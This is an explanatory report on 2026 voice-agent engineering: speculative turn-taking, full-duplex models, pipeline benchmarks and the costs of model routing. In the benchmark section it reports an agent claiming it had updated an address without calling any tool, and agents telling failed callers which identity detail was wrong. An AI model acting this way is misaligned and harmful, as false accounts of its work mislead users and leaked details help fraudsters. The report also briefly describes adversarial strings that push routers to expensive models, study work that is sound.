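Speculative generation means starting a reply before the system is sure that the caller has finished, so that the language model can work during the end-of-turn wait. ElevenLabs added a setting for this at the beginning of February 2026 and calls it speculative turn-taking. Limebear uses the same name for the whole system that decides when to speak, which causes some confusion. The ElevenLabs setting covers only starting the model early.

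ElevenLabs warns that the setting "May increase LLM costs" but doesn't say by how much. Telnyx, a company that sells phone and voice services to developers, gives figures for Flux, a transcription model from the speech company Deepgram. ElevenLabs' results may differ.

Flux continually estimates its confidence that the speaker has finished. Telnyx's *End-of-Turn Detection* explains that developers can set two confidence thresholds. At the lower one, typically 0.3 to 0.5, the agent starts preparing a reply. At the higher one, 0.7 by default, the system confirms the end of the turn. In the order example, a caller who pauses after "Has my order shipped yet" might raise the confidence above 0.4, and the model would start answering. When the caller continues with "or is it still processing?", the system cancels that reply and later sends a second request with the whole question.

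Telnyx estimates that this saves 150 to 250 ms and requires 50 to 70% more language-model calls. The saving follows from the timing. Suppose that the system confirms the end of a turn after *W* milliseconds of silence and then needs *G* milliseconds to produce the first sound. Without speculation, the caller waits *W* + *G*. If the system starts generating after *E* milliseconds and holds the audio until confirmation, the caller waits for *W* or *E* + *G*, whichever is longer. The saving is therefore

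min(*W* − *E*, *G*).

In the budget, *W* is 500 ms and *G* is 575 ms (100 for the engine, 400 for the language model and 75 for Flash). If the system starts the model after 300 ms of silence, the delay falls by 200 ms, from 1,075 to 875 ms. That saving is in the middle of Telnyx's range. Across the whole range, the delay would be between 825 and 925 ms.

Under the same formula, a slower language model increases *G*, but the saving remains *W* − *E*. If the first token took 1,400 ms instead of 400, speculation would reduce the delay from 2,075 to 1,875 ms, which a caller would barely notice. To save more, the system would have to start earlier, when the caller is less likely to have finished, so it would discard more replies.

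At Telnyx's range, a 20-turn call makes 10 to 14 extra requests to the language model and saves 3 to 5 seconds of waiting in total. If the extra requests are spread evenly through the call, the 68,500 input tokens in the earlier example become roughly 103,000 to 116,000. The bill should rise by a smaller proportion, because a discarded request and its replacement are nearly identical and the supplier may charge its lower rate for the repeated part. Canceled replies also produce fewer output tokens than complete ones.

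With a cheap model, saving a fifth of a second on each turn is probably worth the extra cost. With a frontier model, the time saved is the same, but each discarded request costs much more. Even Deepgram, which built the feature, describes waiting for the confirmed end of a turn as "Ideal for majority of developers". ElevenLabs lets customers turn speculation on or off for each workflow stage, so a business could use it for routine questions but not complex ones.

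### Tool calls that cannot be undone

Discarding an unfinished reply does no harm, since the caller never hears it, but a tool call can have effects that outlast the discarded reply. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation* gives the example of a caller who says "that's all I need". The system is moderately confident that the caller has finished, so the model calls a function that ends the call. The caller then adds, "actually, put me through to a person", but the agent has already hung up.

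Deepgram's agents hold their audio until the system confirms the end of the turn, but by default they run functions as soon as the model requests them, without waiting for that confirmation. Most functions only read data, and running those early accounts for much of the time saved. An unnecessary order lookup does no damage, but a function that changes something can, such as one that charges a card or books a table for a caller who is about to name a different day.

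Canceling the function afterwards isn't reliable. When a caller resumes speaking, Deepgram marks the turn's function calls as canceled and tells the customer's app to stop working on any it has received. But if a request has already reached the business's server, the server may have charged the card, and Deepgram can only ignore the response.

In September 2026 Deepgram added a setting named defer_until_eot, where "eot" stands for end of turn. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed* explains that the system holds any function with this setting until it confirms that the caller has finished. If the caller keeps talking, the system discards the function call before it runs. Other functions in the same turn still run immediately, so a payment can wait without delaying a lookup. The setting is off by default, so developers have to identify each risky function themselves.

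The after-speech mode in ElevenAgents should provide similar protection, as long as the agent doesn't speak until the turn has ended. It also gives the caller a chance to object after hearing what the agent is about to do. In late April 2026, ElevenLabs announced that workflow stages dedicated to running a tool "now correctly respect" the tool's timing mode, which implies that some had previously run tools before the agent finished its sentence.

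Immediate mode is riskier. ElevenLabs describes its speculative setting only in terms of the model's response, so it is unclear whether an immediate tool can run before the caller has finished speaking. A cautious customer would use after-speech mode for every refund, payment and transfer, and could also turn off speculation in the workflow stages that contain them.

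## May to September 2026: models that listen while they speak

In a pipeline, software outside the language model has to determine whether the caller has finished. Eagerness levels, speculative generation and lists of words to ignore all compensate for this weakness. On 11 May 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that trains its own models, previewed a voice model that does this itself. OpenAI described a similar system, GPT-Live, in August. ElevenLabs replied that separate stages still have the advantage, and LiveKit argued that turn-taking shouldn't depend on any model supplier.

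### TML-Interaction-Small

*Interaction Models: A Scalable Approach to Human-AI Collaboration* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes the lab's model, TML-Interaction-Small, which processes a conversation in slices of 200 ms. In each slice, the model takes in sound, along with any video or text, and generates 200 ms of output, which can be speech or silence. The slices form one continuous sequence, so the model's record of the conversation includes pauses, overlaps and how long everything took.

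A caller might ask "Has my order shipped yet", hesitate for 600 ms, and add "or is it still processing?" The pause lasts three slices, and in each one the model can either speak or wait. If it starts too early, it hears the caller continue and can stop a slice or two later. No other component has to detect the interruption and cut the audio.

Thinking Machines Lab's argument for this design draws on "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that benefit from more computing power eventually outperform hand-built systems. A voice activity detector is much less intelligent than the language model it works with, and the company argues that this limits the whole agent. It expects that if timing is part of the model, a larger model will also have better timing, but it hasn't shown this because it has published interaction results for only one model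 size.

The design also allows behavior that end-of-turn detection could never trigger. Users can ask the model to translate while they are still talking, correct their pronunciation as they speak, or remind them to breathe every four seconds. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a typical commercial voice system asked to count push-ups might answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, waiting for a spoken cue that never comes. A company that handles refunds by phone needs little of this, though live translation could be useful.

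Working in real time limits the model's size. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them at a time, and Thinking Machines Lab's larger models are still too slow for live conversation. Silence takes up space in the model's context, since a ten-minute call produces 3,000 slices whether or not anyone is speaking. The company acknowledges that very long sessions need careful management. A poor internet connection also makes the experience much worse.

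When a task needs longer thought, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a background model, which reasons, searches and uses tools. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking and listening. As results arrive, it brings them into the conversation at a moment that suits what the user is doing. On Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, TML-Interaction-Small scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model.

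The Decoder compared the model to earlier full-duplex models such as Moshi and Nemotron VoiceChat, which are smaller and built mainly for speed. Thinking Machines Lab claims that its model combines good timing with strong reasoning.

### What the FD-bench scores mean

Most of the evidence for good timing comes from a test that Thinking Machines Lab calls FD-bench. Its description matches Full-Duplex-Bench, which researchers at National Taiwan University and elsewhere developed. Lu and colleagues list a separate benchmark named FD-Bench. The company credits outside organizations for competitors' scores on two of its other tests but not on this one, so it apparently ran FD-bench on every system itself.

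| System | Delay before replying (v1) | Average for overlapping speech (v1.5) | Tasks completed with tools (v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 68%, with background model |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 48% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 48% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 52% |
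| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 s | 39.0 | 50% |

The difference between 0.40 and 1.18 seconds is large, but GPT-Realtime-2 was slower than the model it replaced. The lead over the fastest competitors was less than 0.2 seconds. Even 0.40 seconds is about twice the usual pause between human speakers.

Version 1 of the benchmark also measures mistakes. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to full-duplex speech, the benchmark uses 119 recordings to test whether a system replies when a speaker finishes and 353 to test whether it wrongly starts talking during a pause. Thinking Machines Lab reported only the delay, 0.40 seconds. That figure would be more informative with the error rate, because a system that interrupted at every pause could also have a short delay.

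*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests what a system does when someone speaks over it. The test uses synthetic voices for 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks addressed to another person and 100 snippets of background speech. The system should answer an interruption but carry on speaking in the other three situations. GPT-4o classifies each system's reaction from transcripts.

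The researchers published a separate rate for each situation and did not combine them. Thinking Machines Lab published only an average and didn't explain how it calculated it. One plausible method is to take the plain mean of the four rates of correct behavior. Applied to the five systems that Lin and colleagues tested in 2025, it gives these results:

| System | Answers an interruption | Carries on after a backchannel | Carries on when the user talks to someone else | Carries on over background speech | Mean |
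|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 63.8% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 38.5% |
| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 20.5% |

By this method, Nova Sonic would have almost matched TML-Interaction-Small's 77.8, even though it kept to its previous answer after 71% of interruptions, because carrying on is correct in three of the four situations. TML-Interaction-Small may handle interruptions far better than Nova Sonic did, and its makers write that it "scores well in all of these areas", but the average alone can't confirm that. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *DuplexWorld*, a benchmark for whole conversations, where a system that never acts would get a nearly perfect score for ignoring distractions.

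VentureBeat exaggerated the result when it wrote that the model nearly doubled its main competitors' scores. The model's score of 77.8 was 66% higher than GPT-Realtime-2's and 43% higher than that of Gemini, the closest competitor. Those competing models are also becoming outdated. Google announced a newer live model in September, in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (2026).

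Thinking Machines Lab seems to have recognized the shortage of good tests. On 19 May, it offered grants of $100,000 each for work including "independent, fair evaluations" (*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*, 2026).

The company had promised a limited preview within months, then a wider release and larger models by the end of the year. Its next major release, in July, was instead Inkling, a general-purpose model with 975 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. *Inkling: Our Open-Weights Model* (2026) still described the interaction system as something the company had "previewed". Inkling 2 Small, which takes text and images, followed on 5 November, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Neither is the promised wider release of the interaction model.

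### GPT-Live

OpenAI moved faster from research to product. GPT-Live was already running ChatGPT's voice mode when Uberti and Malkani explained it on 3 August. Its voice model receives sound continuously and determines when to speak, without the turn detector that OpenAI's earlier voice systems used.

The audio travels between the user's device and the voice model on its own path, which stays open throughout the conversation. Tools and other application software run separately, so a slow order lookup delays only its own result, and the voice model can keep listening and talking.

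When a question needs more reasoning or a tool, the voice model delegates it to a frontier model such as GPT-5.5. OpenAI prepares for this at the start of each session by connecting to the frontier model and having it process the initial context. The voice model can keep the conversation going for a while, but the engineers concede that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". ElevenLabs' filler phrases have the same limitation.

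Long conversations need another workaround. When the context becomes too large, OpenAI compresses it and loads the shorter version into a second copy of the model. The first copy keeps talking until the second is ready, and the system then switches to the second without interrupting the audio.

Even without the detector, ChatGPT's screen, its analytics and some of its safety systems still need separate messages, so a server reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing. It has to decide, for example, whether an "okay" spoken over someone else counts as a message. It keeps a provisional version for the screen, which it can correct, and a final one for the records. Deciding who has the turn is still difficult, but it now happens outside the live conversation, so a mistake muddles the transcript instead of interrupting the user. A muddled transcript would still be a problem for a bank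 that has to keep records of its calls.

Before launch, OpenAI secretly ran GPT-Live alongside its existing voice mode on a growing share of real conversations, while users heard only the old system. The test revealed problems that shorter tests had missed, such as delays for users far from OpenAI's servers and memory pressure in long sessions. But Uberti and Malkani describe the response time only as "sub-second" and give no rate of mistaken interruptions, so we can't tell from their account whether GPT-Live's timing is better than a pipeline's.

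In August the version for outside developers was still "upcoming", but OpenAI's documentation now includes its prices and advice on testing. OpenAI recommends that developers judge the conversation and the task separately, because an agent can sound natural while doing the wrong thing.

### ElevenLabs' case for separate stages

By the day after Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, ElevenLabs had adopted the term "interaction models" and had its own page about them, defining them as systems that communicate in real time across audio, video and text. The company wrote that it had been building toward this category "for years" and listed its existing speech models and turn-taking features, none of which handled video.

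Limebear later argued more fully that ElevenLabs can improve or replace one stage at a time and, because it makes the speech components itself, can tune them to work together. With a single model that does everything, a business that likes the voice but not the reasoning may have to replace both, whereas an ElevenLabs customer can switch to another company's language model and keep the voice.

The two advantages partly conflict, because a component tuned to work with the others is harder to replace. ElevenLabs can tune transcription, turn-taking and speech together, but it has the least control over the slowest component, the language model, which another company usually supplies.

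Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced the company's next text-to-speech models, Eleven v4 and the faster v4 Turbo, on 28 September in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. Both support more than 90 languages and follow written directions such as "[said angrily in French accent]". A voice recorded in one language can speak another with a native accent.

ElevenLabs reports that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 in blind comparisons with competing models, ranging from 65% to 81% depending on the competitor. It also reports that v4 Turbo takes a median of about 150 ms to start speaking, compared with 262 to 814 ms for the other models in its chart. The announcement's outside evidence is a first-place ranking from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models.

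The founders write that v4 Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people. They count only the model's processing time, about 100 ms. In the earlier latency budget, replacing Flash with v4 Turbo would raise the total from 1,075 to 1,100 ms. That is a small increase for a more expressive voice, and ElevenLabs could make the switch without changing the language model. But an agent with a better voice can still speak at the wrong moment, and preference tests for voices measure only how a line sounds.

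Three weeks later, ElevenLabs introduced Eleven Realtime, which handles the whole conversation and comes in a cheaper Mini version and a more capable Max. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents them as speech-to-speech models, and developers select one as they would any other model. Each is actually a pipeline whose stages ElevenLabs has already chosen and tuned. Staniszewski had said in 2025 that the company was working on a "truly duplex" model, but Eleven Realtime is not one.

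Kim concedes that single models originally set the standard for natural conversation, while pipelines lost time at every handoff. Kim claims that tuning has removed this disadvantage and kept the benefits of text. Staff can read the text to check whether an agent misheard a word or made a bad decision, and software can remove personal data from the transcript before storage.

Artificial Analysis tested both versions. Max answered 98.8% of Big Bench Audio's 1,000 questions correctly and started speaking after 0.57 seconds on average. Mini answered 75.9% correctly and started after 0.62 seconds. Max completed 87.1% of tasks that required tools, and Mini completed 60.3%. These times show that a pipeline can be quick, but they only measure the delay before the first sound, and the useful part of an answer may come well after that.

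Kim also reports scores of 95.8% for Mini and 94.1% for Max on Full-Duplex-Bench. These aren't comparable with Thinking Machines Lab's 77.8, because the two companies used the benchmark's name for different tests. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Realtime-2 96.1% on its measure of conversational dynamics with minimal reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab gave the same model 46.8 at the same setting. Artificial Analysis's measure covers pauses, ordinary turn changes, interruptions and backchannels, the same four behaviors as version 1 of the benchmark, while Thinking Machines Lab's average covers overlapping speech.

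Eleven Realtime roughly matches OpenAI's turn-based models on a test where many systems now score around 95%. Kim gives no results for side conversations or background speech, where a full-duplex model should have its clearest advantage.

### LiveKit's case for an independent detector

LiveKit agrees with ElevenLabs that the stages should be separate, but disagrees that one supplier should control both the speech models and the timing. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* argues that a business using a transcription service with a built-in turn detector can't change one without changing the other. Switching suppliers may change how the business's agent handles pauses, and the agent can work only in the languages the supplier covers. LiveKit puts the detector in the framework that connects the models, so it works the same way with any of them.

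ElevenLabs' February release is a good example of what LiveKit objects to. The new turn-taking model was on by default for customers who chose the v3 Conversational voice, so their choice of voice also affected when the agent spoke. ElevenLabs would answer that the voice and the turn-taking model work better because it designed them together.

LiveKit's independence also has limits. The full detector is free for agents that run on LiveKit's cloud service, where it is the default. Customers who host their agents elsewhere can use a smaller version with downloadable weights. A full-duplex model has no place for an outside detector, so LiveKit's argument would matter less if most businesses moved to such models.

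The company calls end-of-turn detection "a solved problem" for agents built on its software. It supports this with results from eot-bench, an open test it created using real speech in 14 languages. At an average delay of 300 ms, its detector cut speakers off 9.9% of the time, compared with 12.9% for Deepgram's Flux. At 600 ms, its rate fell to 4.5%, compared with 5.5% for Soniox, another speech company, and 9.9% for Flux.

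If those rates apply to each turn, a caller would be cut off about twice in a 20-turn call at the faster setting and once at the slower one. LiveKit's detector performed best in LiveKit's own test, but most callers would not consider the problem solved.

*TurnBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found plenty of errors. It compared 14 systems, including simple rules, dedicated detectors and full-duplex models prompted to report turn-taking decisions. The best was voice activity projection, which predicts who will speak in the next moments. It caught 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 ms, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of almost a second.

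A dedicated detector came first, which is some evidence against the bitter lesson, at least for now. But the test isn't fair to full-duplex models. They don't normally output explicit turn-taking decisions, and a model may time its own speech well but do poorly at labeling someone else's.

### Whether the caller gets what they called for

Businesses care about timing mainly because bad timing ruins calls. Researchers have begun to test whole calls, in which an agent must talk to a simulated customer and make the right changes in a database. Companies with products to sell took part in all three main benchmarks, but none of these companies makes speech models.

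Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and the customer service company Sierra, built *τ-Voice* from 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom provider. They used simulated callers, voiced with ElevenLabs v3, to test speech-to-speech systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agent passed a task only if it left the database in the correct state and gave the caller the required information.

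The three systems completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks under clean conditions, and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model, completed 85% of the same tasks in text, while GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, completed 54%. Much of the gap therefore reflects the weaker reasoning of models that have to reply at once.

The researchers then added each difficulty separately to the shop tasks. Accents reduced the average success rate by 10 percentage points, more than interruptions and other turn-taking problems (7 points) or noise (4 points). In the failed calls they examined, the most common barrier was identity verification, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. One agent told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address," without having called any tool.

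Good turn-taking didn't guarantee success at tasks either. xAI's system completed the most tasks overall, yet it interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns. OpenAI's system answered every turn and responded fastest, at 0.90 seconds, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, backchannels and side remarks it should have.

These results are already out of date. Sierra reports that the best score on its benchmark rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model about eight months later. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran the 278 tasks itself, the best score was 52.1%, also for an xAI model, and GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8%.

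*DuplexWorld*, from the University of Maryland and the AI data company Centific, is newer and broader. Bhosale and colleagues scored 3,825 conversations with five commercial speech-to-speech systems, covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. The best system, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of tasks on a single attempt, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43%. Again, the systems that conversed best did not complete the most tasks.

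Neither benchmark included a pipeline, so a business can't use either to decide whether to choose one. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) included several. The researchers work at Veris AI and ran the test on its simulation platform. They compared 11 voice agents, among them ElevenLabs' platform, four speech-to-speech models and agents built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. Each agent played a credit card representative in 100 scenarios, each run three times, for 3,300 calls in total. In about a third of the scenarios, the caller tried to get around the rules.

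The agents handled 63.1% of the calls correctly, with scores ranging from 43% to 71%. A Pipecat pipeline scored highest, using Deepgram for transcription, GPT-4.1 mini as its language model and an ElevenLabs voice. No speech-to-speech model beat it, and neither did ElevenLabs' own platform, which used the same language model with ElevenLabs' speech components. The differences near the top may be due to chance because scores varied between repeated runs, and Meyer and colleagues warn against treating the order as definitive.

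The lowest score also went to a Pipecat agent, in which the researchers had replaced every model with one from NVIDIA. The two agents shared a framework and a basic design but finished 28 points apart. This supports ElevenLabs' claim that being able to swap components is valuable, but it also means that a business that picks the wrong components can end up with a pipeline much worse than the alternatives.

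The test exposed a weakness that better timing wouldn't fix. Agents generally refused requests from callers who failed the identity check, but they often told those callers which detail was wrong. A fraudster could then correct that detail and call again.

The difference in speed between designs can be small. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, reports about 755 ms to the first sound for a pipeline with an ElevenLabs voice and about 702 ms for a speech-to-speech model from Qwen. The pipeline's language model alone took from 278 to 784 ms to begin its answer, a range almost ten times as large as the difference between the two designs. The ElevenLabs stage took a steady 220 ms, compared with the 75 ms that the company advertises for Flash's processing alone.

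None of the three whole-call benchmarks included GPT-Live or TML-Interaction-Small. The best current evidence therefore shows that a good pipeline can compete with speech-to-speech models that still take turns, but it doesn't yet show how a pipeline compares with the full-duplex models that prompted the argument.

### A fast model in front of a slow one

The competing designs now all combine a model that can reply within a few hundred milliseconds with a slower one, because the fast model is not yet as capable as one that has time to reason. Thinking Machines Lab pairs its interaction model with a background model, and OpenAI pairs GPT-Live with GPT-5.5. According to Murphy, ElevenLabs' Interaction Engine will make a similar split between cheaper and frontier models.

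They differ in what the fast part does. In the full-duplex systems, it runs the conversation, decides when to call the slower part and keeps talking while it waits. In a pipeline, separate software can manage the timing, so even the cheap language model doesn't need to process speech, which gives ElevenLabs a wider choice of models. But when a pipeline's language model is slow, the agent can only offer a filler phrase, whereas a full-duplex model can answer a follow-up question while it waits.

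In either design, the system can fail to detect that a question needs the stronger model. Big Bench Audio scores give a rough idea of how much this could lower performance. TML-Interaction-Small scored 21 points lower without its background model, and Eleven Realtime Mini scored 23 points lower than Max.

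## 11 November 2026: what Interaction Engine does

ElevenLabs has described Interaction Engine in two short paragraphs of Murphy's announcement. In the first, Murphy explains its purpose by saying that an agent doesn't need a frontier model at every step, and that the company's researchers have been working on "which models to use, how, and when". According to the second, the engine "starts with the rhythm of the conversation", managing turns and interruptions. It can also give triage to a cheaper model and complex tasks to a frontier model.

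Murphy doesn't explain how the engine would recognize a complex task, which models it would choose from or what it would cost. The announcement includes no test results or release date. It lists the engine among ElevenLabs' models rather than the upgrades to ElevenAgents, so customers can't yet tell whether it will be a setting in their existing agents or a separate product.

ElevenLabs' later material doesn't fill these gaps. Its changelog includes changes as small as a new delete button for sound effects, but as of 2 December, three weeks after the Summit, it had no entry for Interaction Engine. In its summary of Staniszewski's keynote, ElevenLabs describes a talk about how people and AI should work together and doesn't mention the engine. As of early December 2026, outsiders still have nothing to test.

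### What ElevenAgents could already do

Most of the engine's stated functions already exist in ElevenAgents in some form. The platform has a turn-taking model, eagerness levels and interruption controls. In the weeks before the Summit, ElevenLabs also added turn prediction to its live transcription service. Each time the service sends a partial transcript from a supported model, it estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, much as Deepgram's Flux does.

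For about a year, developers had also been able to set a different language model for each workflow stage. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Agent Workflows* recommended light models for classification and routing and more accurate ones for complex reasoning, nearly the same division Murphy describes. In the post's example, a light model classifies the request, and a billing or support sub-agent handles it. A person takes over if the system's confidence falls below a threshold. By 14 October 2025, ElevenLabs had added workflows to its Python and JavaScript software kits and let customers choose the model for each conversation.

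ElevenLabs came closer to automatic routing on 2 November 2026, nine days before the Summit, when it extended its "update state" feature to change the language model for the rest of a conversation. Developers can add this as a workflow stage, which always changes the model, or as a tool, which the model can choose whether to call. A developer could therefore start every call on a cheap model and instruct it to switch to a frontier model if the caller disputes a bill. After the switch, even a simple "yes" from the caller would go to the frontier model, unless the developer had also written an instruction to switch back.

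ElevenAgents also changes models when one fails. ElevenLabs' *LLM Cascading* gives API errors, timeouts and empty responses as examples of failures. Researchers often use "cascade" for a system that passes weak answers to a stronger model, but none of ElevenLabs' examples covers a fluent but wrong answer.

| Stated function of Interaction Engine | Already in ElevenAgents | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
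| Starts and stops speaking at the right moments | Turn-taking model, eagerness levels, interruption controls | Unknown |
| Uses a cheaper model for triage | A cheap model in the first workflow stage | Works without a workflow |
| Brings in a frontier model for harder tasks | A later workflow stage, or "update state" | Judges difficulty itself, perhaps on every turn |
| Manages both timing and model choice | Separate settings | Uses each decision to improve the other |

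The possible additions are inferences from Murphy's wording. Combining models is not new, since ElevenLabs had already described its orchestration engine as using several models for each answer to balance intelligence, speed and cost. The clearest difference is that a workflow's designer has to predict which stages will be hard, while Interaction Engine would identify them during the call, even when the call doesn't go as the designer expected.

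### How model routing works

One way to route a request is to classify it before answering. A small model reads the caller's latest words, perhaps with some of the earlier conversation, and estimates how likely the cheap model is to answer well. If the estimate is above a threshold, the cheap model answers; otherwise, the frontier model does. A higher threshold sends more requests to the frontier model, which costs more but should produce fewer mistakes.

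With escalation, the cheap model answers every request first, another program scores the answer, and the frontier model gets the request if the score is too low. Judging an answer is easier than predicting its quality from the question. But each escalated request requires paying for two answers, and the caller has to wait for both.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested escalation in *FrugalGPT*. They trained a small model to score answers and used its scores to decide when to pass a question along a chain of language models, from cheap to expensive. On news headlines about gold prices, the chain matched GPT-4's accuracy at 98% lower cost. Savings on their other two tests were 73% for classifying legal sentences and 59% for reading comprehension.

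In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The routers classified each question, then sent it to either GPT-4 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper model. The best routers cut costs by more than 85% on open-ended chat questions, 45% on multiple-choice exam questions and 35% on school mathematics, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. On the exam questions, routers trained only on the votes did little better than chance, but they improved once the researchers added about 1,500 similar questions to the training data.

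The models in both studies are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a router would save today. The variation between tasks is more useful. A router that works well on general chat may misjudge which questions are hard for a telecom provider's support line, so ElevenLabs would probably need examples from each industry, or even each customer.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2025) combined the two methods. After each answer, the system could stop or try any other model, instead of moving to the next one in a fixed order. It beat either method alone, but it needed accurate estimates of answer quality. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (Yang Li, 2025) found that looking up similar past questions and checking which model had done best on them often worked as well as more elaborate routers. This could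 suit customer support, where agents hear the same questions thousands of times.

People can also manipulate routers. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues got routers to send questions to the expensive model by adding a short string of text to each question. Few callers could pronounce such a string, but someone using a text chat could paste it in.

ChatGPT tested routing on a much larger scale. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on factors such as the type of conversation and its difficulty. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". That December, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for people on its free and cheapest plans and gave them the fast model by default. WIRED reported that slow answers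 had put some people off, and callers waiting in silence are unlikely to be more patient than people waiting at a screen.

Some business software still uses automatic routing. Elastic's agent platform sends some light, urgent operations to a small model, and customers can't turn this off.

ElevenLabs has not said which method Interaction Engine uses. Picking a model for each part of an exchange sounds like classification, but Murphy also writes that a frontier model "steps in", which could mean escalation. The engine might instead automate the handover between workflow stages, or keep the cheap model talking while the frontier model works, as in GPT-Live. These designs would differ in cost and in how the conversation sounds to callers.

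### What routing saves on a 20-turn call

Suppose that a call has 20 turns of equal cost and the router sends 14 of them to a model that costs one tenth as much as the frontier model. The language-model bill would be

(6 + 14 × 0.1) / 20 = 37%

of the cost of using the frontier model throughout. Price differences can be much larger than this. Softcery's *Choosing LLMs for AI Agents in 2026*, a guide from a software company's blog, gives input prices of $0.10 per million tokens for Qwen 3.5 Flash and $5 for Claude Opus 4.7.

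The router also adds to the bill. A small classifier that reads only the latest turn might add less than one percentage point. A language model that is priced like the cheap model and reads the whole conversation every time adds 10 points, which raises the bill to 47%. With escalation, the cheap model answers all 20 turns and the frontier model repeats six, which costs 40% before scoring. If scoring an answer costs as much as writing it, the total is 50%.

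If the router sends two of the 14 easy turns to the frontier model by mistake, the cost rises from 37% to 46%, which is easy to see on the bill. A business that watched only its spending would miss the opposite mistake. Suppose the router sends two of the six hard turns to the cheap model, which answers badly, and the caller has to ask again each time before reaching the frontier model. The cost rises only to 38%, although the call now has 22 turns and two wrong answers.

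Later turns cost more because the history is longer. In the earlier example of 2,000 tokens of instructions and 150 per exchange, the 37% figure still holds for input if the frontier model takes every third turn, six in all. If it takes the last six turns, the figure is 45%, which may be more realistic for a support call that starts with an identity check and ends with a dispute.

Caching reduces the savings much further. Suppliers typically charge 10 to 25% of the normal price for recently processed text, according to Softcery. But each model has its own cache, so the frontier model can't reuse what the cheap model has read. With a cached price of 10%, the input costs compare as follows:

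| When the frontier model answers | Share of all-frontier cost, no caching | Share of all-frontier cost, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Every third turn | 37% | 63% |
| The last six turns | 45% | 70% |
| Every third turn, but its cache expires each time | 37% | 191% |

Without routing, caching cuts the frontier model's input from 68,500 tokens to the equivalent of 11,215 at full price, because the model reads most of the text at full price only once. With routing, two models each have to read the instructions and history at full price at least once. In the worst case, the frontier model reads everything at full price on each of its six turns, and the routed call costs almost twice as much as using the frontier model alone.

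That worst case should be uncommon on a phone call, because suppliers generally keep caches for at least a few minutes. It is more likely if the router rarely uses the frontier model or splits the call among many models. Output tokens get no cache discount, so including them would bring every figure in the last column closer to 37%.

At $5 per million input tokens, reading the whole call would cost about 34 cents without caching and 5.6 cents with it. Routing only every third turn to the frontier model would save about 22 cents without caching but only 2 cents with it. For comparison, a five-minute call cost 50 cents at ElevenLabs' 2024 launch price of $0.10 a minute. Businesses with long instructions, many tools or a lot of reasoning could save much more, but for a short, well-cached call, the cheap model's speed may matter more than the savings.

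The first reading also causes a delay. If the frontier model joins on turn 15, it must process 4,100 tokens, compared with about 150 new ones if it had answered the previous turn. At an illustrative 10,000 tokens per second, the longer reading takes 0.4 seconds. ElevenLabs could prepare the frontier model at the start of the call, as OpenAI does for GPT-Live, but it would then pay for that reading even on calls that never needed the stronger model.

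### Why the choice of model affects timing

In the earlier latency budget, everything except the language model takes 675 ms. If the cheap model needs 250 ms to produce its first token and the frontier model needs 1,400 ms, the caller waits 925 ms for one and 2,075 ms for the other. These model speeds are assumptions, but ElevenLabs reported in 2025 that a small model it hosted, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced its first sentence in under 150 ms. ElevenLabs' *Models* now lists Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as a hosted model. Hosting a model alongside the speech software also saves network time.

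If the router sends an easy turn to the slow model, the caller hears an unnecessary pause, such as two seconds of silence after confirming a postcode. If it sends a hard question to the cheap model, the answer comes quickly but may be wrong.

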